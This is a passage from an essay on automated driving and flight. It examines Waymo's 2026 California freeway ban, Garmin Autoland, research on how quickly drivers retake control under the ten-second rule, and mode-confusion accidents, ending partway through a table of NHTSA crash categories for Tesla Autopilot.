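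On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. City rides continued. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

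The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it has gone back to having a human backup there.

The cars failed to recognise that they should not go on, and the lack of anyone to hand back to did not cause that failure. A Level 3 car with the same flaw would not have warned its driver either, but the driver might have looked up. In May, passenger Elliot Slade saw construction signs, flashing lights and police while his Waymo sped up through a construction zone. A person with working controls and permission to use them could have braked. A system that never hands back must therefore detect its own limits very reliably, because the people inside can't correct its mistakes.

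### The licensed operator in British law

If nobody in the car has a duty to drive, someone else has to notice a flat tyre, an ill passenger or a car stuck across a junction. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act assigns this work to a licensed no-user-in-charge operator. According to the Department for Transport, the operator oversees the journey and must detect and respond to problems. It may have to track the vehicle's location and load, talk to passengers or the police, and send out a support vehicle.

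The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It can hire other firms for some of the work, including remote assistance, but keeps ultimate legal responsibility for oversight. The authorised self-driving entity remains responsible for how the car drives, though one company may hold both roles. If a sensor fails and the car stops in a live lane, the self-driving entity would have to explain why the car couldn't reach a safer place, and the operator any delay in getting the passengers and the car off the road.

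The detailed licensing rules are still undecided. The department asked how many vehicles one assistant should support at once, and when operators should be allowed to use remote drivers, who would steer and brake. It suggested three uses at low speed or over short distances: recovering a faulty vehicle, getting past an unusual obstacle, and driving the roads between a motorway and a freight depot. These would be handbacks to somebody in an office, and communication delays and a limited view of the scene would add risk. They are compatible with never handing back mid-activity only if the lorry can wait somewhere safe, such as a lay-by, until the remote driver is ready.

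### One button that lands an aircraft

An aircraft can't pull over, so a system that never hands back control in the air has to land the plane itself. Garmin's Emergency Autoland does this for small aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It can also start automatically if the pilot doesn't respond to its checks after erratic flying or an emergency descent.

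From then on, the system controls the flight. It chooses an airport based on weather, wind and runway length, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the American aviation regulator (the FAA), the system sends an emergency code and a Mayday message, then waits 25 seconds while air traffic controllers move other aircraft. It then sends a second message giving "pilot incapacitation", the chosen runway and the minutes until landing. Passengers hear announcements and see a map showing what the aircraft will do next, and they can press a button to talk to the controllers.

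The system can't detect other traffic, and it doesn't change its route when controllers tell it to. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. After landing, the aircraft stays on the runway, like a car stopped in a live lane, although controllers can keep other aircraft away.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button. The screen then confirms that Autoland is off and shows passengers how to restart it in case someone cancelled it by accident, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. People can therefore take back control mid-activity, but the system doesn't require them to. Supporters of the view can accept this for trained pilots, since someone who chooses to take over is more likely to be ready than someone who has to.

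Autoland had its first full use in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft near Denver. Both pilots were conscious, but their company told FlightGlobal that they left Autoland on because of cloud, ice, mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design. The pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over.

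The all-or-nothing design made it clear who was flying, but it also prevented the pilots from keeping useful parts of the job. The Air Current reports that a nearby pilot recorded one of them saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Changing frequency would have meant cancelling the landing. The false announcement also shows that automatic activation is limited because software can detect that nobody is responding, but may not be able to tell whether a pilot is unconscious or busy with an oxygen mask.

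Reliability is the more serious difficulty. Airliners' automatic landing systems need double or triple redundancy, and regulators expect no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard for Autoland because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. For example, Autoland isn't programmed to break off a landing and try again. A system that succeeds 99 times in 100 would be excellent for passengers whose pilot is unconscious, but could be worse than two healthy pilots. By leaving Autoland on, the crew used it outside the assumption on which it was approved.

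According to The Air Current, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots if the landing had failed, whether or not the pilots had the information they needed to supervise it. A machine that completes an activity without help therefore doesn't remove responsibility from a capable person who could have stopped it. There is little experience to go on, because in October 2026 *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one real activation.

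### Why carmakers retreated from Level 3

Several carmakers have abandoned or postponed the kind of feature the woman uses. Most of the reasons they gave were commercial, so their decisions are weaker evidence that handing back is unsafe than they might appear.

| Carmaker | Decision | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | Shelved its programme in 2025 | Cost, technical difficulty, weak consumer interest |
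| Mercedes-Benz | Halted its US programme; expected to drop the feature from the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026 | Limits on speed, conditions and location reduced demand |
| BMW | Dropping the feature from the updated 7 Series in 2026 | Too little demand to make a profit |

The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, according to S&P Global, but they switched off regularly and worked on few roads. A McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE found that developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo, said carmakers and customers were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze".

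BMW and Mercedes have turned to supervised Level 2 systems, and BMW's can steer hands-free on motorways at up to 130 km/h. If fear of handbacks had been the main reason for the retreat, one would expect companies to switch to cars that need no driver. The retreat is better evidence of what carmakers can sell than of whether drivers can take over safely. Safety and cost do overlap, since carmakers have to pay for extra sensors, for proof that the system works and for crashes that happen while it drives.

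Ford, General Motors and Honda, however, have announced plans for eyes-off driving, and Mercedes intends to return with an improved version in a few years. Ford's Doug Field says such a system can start saving drivers time immediately at an affordable price. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with General Motors, thinks carmakers have only two reasons to offer autonomy: to compete with Waymo or to charge customers more. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better computing to improve the prospects for Level 3, but still expects it to grow more slowly than Level 2.

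### What the rule would exclude

Forbidding handbacks would also rule out features that do part of a trip well. Suppose the woman's car meets a situation it can't handle once every ten hours on average, at random. On a two-hour trip, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2/10), or about 18%. If the car had to stop instead of handing back control, a million such trips would produce about 181,000 interrupted journeys. With one such situation every 10,000 hours, there would be about 200. The rule is workable for a very capable system, but it would make the less capable one almost useless, even though that system could still let her read for hours.

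The danger of a handback also depends on where the activity ends. A feature that works only in traffic jams can prompt the driver to take over as the jam clears. If she doesn't respond, the car can stop while the traffic around it is still slow. This is much less dangerous than stopping on an open motorway, so banning both kinds of handback for the same reason seems excessive.

Supporters of the view can let the car invite the driver to take over, as long as its safety doesn't depend on her accepting. If a map shows roadworks five kilometres ahead, a car travelling at 110 km/h can give her more than two and a half minutes' notice. If she keeps reading, the car can take an exit before the roadworks. This preserves most of the value of a partial activity, but the carmaker has to pay for a car that can always stop safely by itself.

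When there is a crash just ahead, the car has no time to invite the driver to take over early, and there may be no exit it can use. If it can't find a way through, it has to stop in a live lane or hand control to a driver who has just looked up from her book. Which is safer depends partly on how quickly she can take over.

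## Whether people can take back control in the time allowed

Most people can take the wheel within ten seconds of a takeover request. Fewer understand the traffic by then, and a small number have not responded at all. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a transition period of at least ten seconds. Whether ten seconds is long enough depends on how much the driver must do in that time.

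### From the chime to steady driving

When the chime sounds, the woman has to notice it, look up from her book, and work out where the other cars are, what they are doing and why her car needs help. She also has to put the book down, get her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals, decide what to do, and do it. Even then, it takes her a while to steer as steadily as usual. She can do some of these things at the same time, such as putting the book down while she looks up, but she can't sensibly decide to change lanes before she knows whether the next lane is empty.

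Experiments usually time only part of a driver's return to control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common ways to decide when a takeover has happened. Some researchers measure to the first physical sign that the driver is resuming control, such as a hand on the wheel. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

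The time drivers take to touch the wheel is a poor measure of readiness because the movement is close to a reflex. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which people took about the same time to get into position in different situations. If touching the wheel depended on understanding the road, harder situations should have delayed it. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British simulator study, describes a similar result from 2016. Drivers who had been reading or watching videos did not take significantly longer to get their hands back on the wheel, but they then strayed further from the middle of the lane.

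Understanding the traffic takes longer. In a 2017 experiment that the Department for Transport also describes, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. A driver needs much more of this information to move into a gap in the next lane, as a crash scene may require, than to slow down behind a queue.

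### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Its 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range reflects what the researchers asked people to do. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The longest average, about 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. People with that much time may finish what they are reading before they take over. Across the experiments, people took over in 2.25 seconds on average when the situation was highly urgent and in 3.95 seconds when it was not.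 So 2.72 seconds is neither the fastest that people can take over nor the time they need to do it well.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because everything else stays the same.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Looking at something hands-free, compared with doing nothing | +0.29 s |
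| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s (few studies) |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s (few studies) |

What the driver is holding therefore seems to matter more than what she is looking at. A film on the dashboard delays her by about a third of a second, while a phone in her hand delays her by more than a second. The delay from a book is probably closer to that from the phone.

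The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and an average doesn't show how long they take. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation by two of the same researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions happen among the outliers. They also note that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Takeover times tended to vary more in conditions with longer averages, so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

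In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people drove at 70 mph and took back control at their own pace, sometimes after reading and sometimes after just watching the road. The typical time was about four and a half seconds without reading and six seconds with it, but individual takeovers took anywhere from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. Nothing on the road required the drivers to be quick, so the slow takeovers were not failures. Their times are a better guide to a comfortable handback than times from experiments in which the car is about to hit something.

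### The British study of 2025

The Department for Transport's study is the closest match to the woman's situation. Its analysis covered 87 people at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Each made eight short motorway drives in a simulator. After two to four minutes of automated driving, the car requested a takeover with a beep and a visual alert, either because roadworks lay ahead or because a traffic jam had cleared. The researchers told participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, gave them up to 30 seconds and did not mention the ten-second rule.

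| What the person was doing | Average at UCL (standard deviation) | Average at Loughborough (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, before roadworks | 3.1 s (2.1) | 3.6 s (2.0) |
| Drinking water | 3.1 s (1.9) | 3.9 s (1.9) |
| Reading a magazine | 4.3 s (3.4) | 4.5 s (2.8) |
| Doing a puzzle with a pen | 4.4 s (2.2) | 4.7 s (2.7) |
| Playing a game on a handheld phone | 4.6 s (3.2) | 5.3 s (3.5) |

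The fastest takeover took 0.7 seconds, after drinking water, and the slowest took 24.4 seconds, after reading a magazine. The report's main findings don't include how many people needed more than ten seconds, but the averages and spreads allow a rough estimate. Most takeover times are short and a few are much longer, a pattern that a log-normal distribution often fits. For magazine readers at UCL, a log-normal distribution with the same average and spread as the measured times has a median of 3.4 seconds, close to the observed 3.5, and implies that about 6% of takeovers would take more than ten seconds. People who knew they had only ten seconds would probably do better, but even a rate of one or two in a hundred would matter if thousands of cars issued takeover requests every day.

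Taking over quickly also didn't mean that a driver was ready. At UCL, only 12% of the people playing a game on a handheld phone had fully stopped and put it away when they took over, compared with about 90% of those reading a magazine. Some drove with the game's music still playing and kept glancing back at the phone, or tried again to switch it off. Others drove with a pen in their hand. Drivers at both sites mostly looked at the road ahead and the speedometer, and hardly any used the mirrors to work out what was around them.

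The two sites produced very different results for the phone. At Loughborough, 83% of participants put it away properly. There may be several reasons for the difference, as the Loughborough group had only 24 people and used a different simulator. Loughborough participants also had to say "Ready to drive" before taking control, which may have prompted them to get ready, whereas at UCL they only had to touch the wheel or pedals. The study was not designed to test this explanation, but it would be easy to test.

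### After the driver takes over

Natasha Merat and colleagues studied the last stage of a handback in a simulator experiment published in 2014. They switched the automation off either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. During that time, they steered better if the automation had been switched off at regular, predictable intervals.

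Road studies show something similar for attention. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, reports that drivers need at least 15 seconds before they look at the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving.

A driver can drift a little within her lane, or glance at the dashboard more than usual, without hitting anything, so neither result means that the car is dangerous for that long. But if a lorry brakes in front of her 12 seconds after the chime, she will be less attentive and steer less steadily than a driver who has been at the wheel for an hour. Her ability returns gradually, over several times the usual takeover time, which is awkward for any rule that treats her as a normal driver as soon as she touches the controls.

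The effect of sleep is much less clear. The figure for closed eyes in the 2019 analysis rests on five studies at most, and a person with closed eyes may be wide awake. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their other comparisons because most experiments hadn't recorded it. Someone who has been asleep can be groggy for many minutes after waking. British and UN rules require the person to stay awake, but two hours on an empty motorway will still make some people sleepy. Reading may even help people stay alert. In a 2015 experiment that the Department for Transport cites, 6% of people who read or watched videos showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 27% of those who had to supervise the automation.

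### What simulators leave out

Almost all these numbers come from simulators. Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. In a simulator, researchers can put a crashed lorry in the same place for every participant without endangering anyone. Simulators are good for comparisons, such as whether using a phone delays a driver's response more than watching a film does, but less good for establishing how many seconds a driver will need on a real road.

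Measured takeover times could be too long or too short. People in a simulator know that nothing can hurt them, so they may take their time. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. The Department for Transport reports that takeovers on the road took about 3 seconds on average in work by Eriksson and Stanton. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But the people in cars like these were test drivers, whose job was to watch for trouble.

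However, participants in an experiment know that a takeover request is coming. In the British study they had one every few minutes. The woman might use her feature for ten hours before she gets a request, and by then she may have forgotten what the chime means. People were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so studies with many takeovers per person probably overestimate how prepared drivers would be in ordinary use.

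Road experiments have their own limits, because researchers can't ethically stage a near-collision on a motorway. Many use a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden human drives while the participant believes the car is automated. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used one to study eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back behind a dummy steering wheel, with screens showing the view ahead and the side mirrors, and said what they were thinking. They received 88 takeover requests and took over another 43 times without being asked.

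The assessors kept watching the traffic even when the system was on, and the researchers conclude that safe use of Level 3 requires active monitoring. That would defeat the purpose of Level 3. But the researchers had told the assessors that monitoring the system was their main task, and the assessors judge other drivers for a living. The experiment therefore shows how experts supervise such a car, but provides little evidence about what happens when a driver reads instead, as Level 3 allows.

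### Is ten seconds enough?

Regulation 157 requires the system to request that the driver take over when it reaches its limits. If the problem is foreseeable, such as the motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop safely before that point if nobody responds. If the problem is unexpected, such as debris or a sudden change in the weather, the driver must normally still get at least ten seconds to respond. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving, gives visual and audible warnings, and pauses whatever is playing on its built-in screens. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which it can also begin sooner after a serious failure.

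Regulation 157 originally applied only up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes while performing the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres every second.

| Event | Time after the request | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in the 2019 analysis | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| End of the minimum transition period | 10 s | 361 m |
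| Attention to the road back to normal | 15 s or more | 542 m or more |
| Slowest takeover in the British study | 24.4 s | 881 m |
| Steering steady again | 35–40 s | 1,260–1,440 m |

These distances limit what a takeover request can be used for. If the car waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop. To give the driver her full ten seconds and still stop short of a hazard, the car needs notice of it from about 524 metres away. A map or traffic report can provide that much notice, but the car's own sensors often can't. If they detect a stationary lorry at 250 metres, the car will reach it in just under seven seconds at full speed, so it has to brake or steer around the lorry by itself. At 60 km/h, the distance needed falls to about 200 metres, which is much easier to achieve. Ten seconds is therefore a reasonable allowance for roadworks,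 bad weather or the end of the motorway, but a driver who needs that long can't be the backup for sudden obstacles at high speed.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf say in *Considering human/machine interactions*, a guide for engineers, that the literature suggests 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover. They cite a single study from 2015. According to Liang and colleagues, that study tested only a ten-second interval, so it could not show whether eight seconds would be enough or whether fifteen would be better.

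Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommend a time budget, meaning the time between the request to take over and the car reaching its limit. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that seven seconds works better than four does not show that seven is enough. The best support for ten seconds comes from a 2018 study that tested six budgets between 3 and 60 seconds and judged ten acceptable.

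Liang and colleagues propose calculating the budget from two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the driver to steady the car and deal with the situation after her first deliberate input. In the studies that reported enough data, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, which is within ten seconds. But a driver who takes eight seconds to respond would need 14 seconds to have the same buffer, and the slowest magazine reader in the British study would need about 30. The buffers also come from the same recommendations, so they are too short if the recommendations are.

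A longer time budget isn't always better, because people may take a request that comes long before anything is visibly wrong for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues think outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse, though they describe this pattern only roughly. They recommend adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need in the current situation and adds a suitable buffer. This prediction is difficult. Sensors in the wheel and pedals work well, but cameras that track the eyes are less reliable in poor light or when their view is blocked, and measures of mental state, such as heart rate, are still unreliable. If the car underestimates how long a slow driver needs, it could give her less time than a fixed budget would.

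Regulators have not settled how long people should have to take back control. The Department for Transport calls ten seconds a de facto international benchmark, but the draft of the 2026 UN rules let manufacturers choose the length. The guidance that would help authorities judge a manufacturer's choice is also a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that a UN working party wants it ready for possible adoption in March 2027. Britain has not yet decided on a minimum, and the Department for Transport has asked whether the demand to take back control should vary with the situation and the user.

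The evidence favours a fixed minimum time for drivers to take back control, with the car required to give more when it can. Drivers vary too much for one number to suit them all, so ten seconds should not be treated as sufficient, but this variation is a poor reason to allow less. A manufacturer that chooses its own period also has an interest in making it short, at least in Britain, where the driver's immunity ends with that period.

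### If nobody responds

In 2019 Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan published a critique of SAE's definition of Level 3, which expects the fallback user to respond appropriately to a takeover request. They objected that a person who has been allowed to turn away from the road may be unable to respond properly in the time available, so a definition that depends on her response leaves out the most dangerous case. They analysed ways to improve the definition by specifying what the system should do when the user doesn't respond.

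A designer who accepts this objection has several options.

| What the car does if nobody responds | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off when it reaches its limit | Simple to build | Nobody is driving |
| Keeps driving and repeats the request | Helps people who are slow | The car may enter a situation it can't handle |
| Slows down while it repeats the request | Gains time and makes a crash less severe | Faster traffic comes up behind |
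| Stops by itself | Doesn't depend on the person | It may have to stop in a live lane |

In experiments, the automation commonly switches off at its limit whether or not the person is ready to take over. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a study of takeover requests adapted to the user, the simulated car drove itself until the participant pressed a button or until the automation reached its limit and switched off, seven seconds after the request. This is a sensible way to measure how people respond, but a real car should not be built to do it.

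The second and third options work well together when the limit is some distance away. Slowing from 130 to 80 km/h as soon as the request goes out would give the driver more time before the car reached the roadworks. If she still didn't respond, the car would have less speed to lose.

Regulation 157 requires the fourth, and the 2026 rules take the same approach. Regulators have therefore largely accepted Inagaki and Sheridan's point, whatever the wording of SAE's definition. But the stop isn't always safe, so how well the driver takes over still matters.

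A driver who responds too early is a harder problem than one who doesn't respond, because the car can at least detect from the lack of response that something is wrong. If the driver grabs the wheel after one second with her eyes still on her book, a car that checks only for a hand on the wheel will register the handback as successful and turn off the automated driving.

### What a good takeover request would do

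Drivers take back control better when they already expect the request. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers who could anticipate it responded about half a second faster, and in the 2014 experiment a predictable switch led to steadier steering. For roadworks on the map, the car could give an informal warning minutes ahead and make the formal request later, which would reduce the risk that the driver dismisses an early request as a false alarm. The Dutch road experiment used a version of this, with an orange screen and a chime for non-urgent requests and a red screen for urgent ones.

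The request should also reach the driver through more than one sense. A driver looking at a book can't see a dashboard light, and one who is deaf or wearing headphones may miss a chime. The time saved varies widely between experiments. The few studies behind the 2019 figure suggest that sound or vibration saves 1.4 seconds compared with a visual signal alone. In a 2019 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal and 1.95 seconds to respond to light, sound and vibration together, a saving of only about half a second. For most drivers, preventing a missed request is a stronger reason to use several signals than saving time.

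There are good reasons to tell her why the car needs her, but little direct evidence that it helps. Participants in the British study often looked in the wrong places, and takeovers before roadworks were slower and more variable than takeovers as a jam cleared. The researchers think people could understand the situation sooner if a clearer display explained the request. The woman would know what to look for if she saw "Roadworks ahead, slow to 50", whereas with a chime she would know only that something had happened. Nobody in that study received such a message, so it is still a reasonable guess that one would help. The message would have to be very short or spoken aloud so that she wouldn't be reading the dashboard when she should be looking at the road.

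Automation sometimes fails without alerting the driver to take over. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which this happened. Drivers took longer to recover and left their lane more often when they had been doing a visual task away from the road than when they had only been monitoring the road. A better chime wouldn't help with such failures, so a car that can't detect them shouldn't allow drivers to look away.

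Before the car hands back control, it should check that the driver is ready. Regulation 157 already requires the car to confirm that she is in her seat with her belt fastened. It counts her as available only if at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown that she is in the past 30 seconds. These checks establish that she is awake, but not that she has looked at the road. The readiness check in the 2026 rules goes further and refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of late amendments.

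A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't tell whether she has understood what is around her. She could look at the road for two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is beside her. A better check might require her to watch the road for a few seconds, glance at the mirrors, have both hands free, and deliberately confirm that she is ready, as with the spoken confirmation at Loughborough. Each extra condition makes it less likely that she is wrongly classed as ready but takes more time, so the car must be able to keep driving safely while it waits.

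A check can also do harm if it stops someone who has good reason to act. Suppose the woman looks up and sees a child on the hard shoulder whom the car hasn't detected. She should be able to swerve at once, without first passing a camera check. Merat and Louw raise the opposite case, asking whether a system that is working properly should give control to an impaired driver who wants it. They think people should have less authority to take over after long periods of automation. That seems right for an ordinary handback, where a delay does little harm, but much riskier in an emergency, because the car would have to judge correctly that she was wrong. The safest compromise is probably to apply the strict check when the car starts the handback, but let a firm push on the wheel or brake override it, with the car ready to take over again if she lets go.

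## Whether people know who is in control

An alert, quick and skilled driver can still crash because she thinks the car is driving when it isn't. Extra time does little to prevent this kind of mode confusion, because a driver who doesn't know she has to steer won't start steering.

The problem is especially serious for the view that responsibility moves with control all at once. On that view, if control passes to a person without her noticing, she gains duties she doesn't know about, and it is hard to blame her for neglecting them.

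### How mode errors happen

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a machine but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. For example, someone who types a password with caps lock on presses the correct keys, but the letters come out in the wrong case. The small light that shows caps lock is on is easy to overlook.

Each extra mode adds a chance that people won't know who is in control. If either the driver or the car can steer, and either can control the speed, there are four combinations. Self-driving adds a fifth, in which the car also watches the road. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a BMW 740d for the Dutch government. The car has six features that take over some or all of these tasks, from plain cruise control to Personal Pilot, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams.

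Automatic mode changes make errors more likely. A driver who presses a button expects something to change, but she gets no such cue when the car changes mode by itself. The BMW's manual lists more than thirty conditions for Personal Pilot, including a dry road, a queue of traffic and a driver without gloves. A driver can't keep track of them all, so she depends on the car to alert her when one is no longer met.

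Partial overrides make it even harder to know who is in control. A driver who pushes on the steering wheel may take over the steering while the car still controls the speed. Because the car feels much as it did before, she may not realise she has taken over the steering.

A clearer display can't prevent every kind of mode confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues distinguish three causes: misperceiving what the system is doing, misunderstanding how it works, and misjudging what this means for safety. A driver may know that lane-keeping assistance is on and still wrongly believe that it can handle merging traffic while she looks away.

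### Two accidents after a partial override

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude, and tried to find out whether the fault was in the wheel or the bulb. While they were busy, the aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

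The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes. It also looked at how the autopilot could have stopped holding altitude, and a push of about 15 pounds on the captain's control column was enough to cancel the altitude hold while leaving the autopilot on. The captain may have leaned on the column when he turned to speak to the flight engineer.

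On the first officer's side, the threshold was about 20 pounds. A push between the two thresholds could therefore switch off the captain's altitude-hold light while the first officer's stayed on. A chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet, but nobody reacted. It came from the flight engineer's station, and he had gone below to look at the wheel.

Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed in Siberia on 23 March 1994, killing all 75 people on board. The captain had let his teenage son sit in his seat with the autopilot on. The boy held the control wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. The autopilot then stopped controlling the ailerons, the wing surfaces that tilt the aircraft to one side, but kept its other functions. No alarm sounded, though one would have in the Soviet aircraft the pilots had flown before. The boy was the first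 to remark that the aircraft was turning. By the time the pilots understood what was happening, the aircraft was banking too steeply to recover safely.

People made serious mistakes in both accidents, and a better display would not excuse a captain who puts a child at the controls. But both autopilots had the same weakness. A fairly modest force gave one part of the flying back to people while the autopilot stayed on, so anyone who checked only whether it was on would have thought nothing had changed.

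### How pilots hand over to each other

Two human pilots avoid confusion about who is in control with a spoken routine that American flying instructors teach from the first lessons. The pilot who is flying says, "You have the flight controls." The second pilot takes hold of them and replies, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to check that the second pilot is flying.

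Each step, including the third, gives one of the pilots information they lacked. After the first step, the pilot who is flying doesn't know whether the other has heard, and so keeps flying. The reply confirms that the other pilot has heard. The repetition then tells the second pilot that the first has heard the reply and is letting go. If either of them mishears or says nothing, the first pilot still has the controls. They also hand over all the flying at once, so neither has to wonder who is looking after the altitude.

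A car could hand over control in much the same way pilots do. It would prompt the driver to take over, wait until she gripped the wheel, and then confirm that she was driving before it stopped steering. A car that just stops chiming when she touches the wheel leaves out the confirmation. The comparison has limits, because pilots train together and listen for each other's replies, while a driver may get her first takeover request months after buying the car.

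### What drivers believe about their cars

Van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise three studies of people driving a Tesla Model S on real roads. In 2017 Mica Endsley published a record of her six months with the car. Her most frequent problem was mode confusion. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the indicator lever, and several times she made the car speed up when she meant to change lanes.

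Victoria Banks and colleagues reported in 2018 that drivers frequently thought the car was in one mode when it was in another, even though they were alert and keen to stay in control. Kyle Wilson and colleagues found the same in 2020. Some participants believed the car was steering when it was controlling only the speed, or nothing at all. Often they discovered the mistake only because a researcher told them or the car did something odd. The dashboard displayed the mode correctly, but one man looked for the large blue symbol for automatic steering, and saw it was missing, only after he noticed that he was having to keep the car in its lane himself.

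These studies show that mode confusion happens to attentive people, but they can't show how often. Endsley's had one driver, and all three used the same model in versions that are now several years old. None of the confusion they recorded led to a dangerous situation. Mode confusion is also hard to measure, because a driver who reacts late may be confused about the mode or just tired.

Surveys reach more people but measure something slightly different. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2022 on a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, in which 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. Some may have known they were supposed to watch the road and felt comfortable anyway, so these figures combine confusion with overconfidence.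 The differences between systems suggest that design, marketing or the kind of buyer matters a good deal.

### Tesla's cancelled steering

The largest body of crash evidence comes from the American road safety regulator's investigation of Autopilot, a Level 2 system with two features. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control controls its speed and its distance from the car in front. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. Unless the driver realised she had switched off Autosteer, the car continued at the same speed with nobody steering.

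NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver seems to have cancelled Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
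| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: unclear, another vehicle at fault, or Autopilot not fully on | 377 | 15 |

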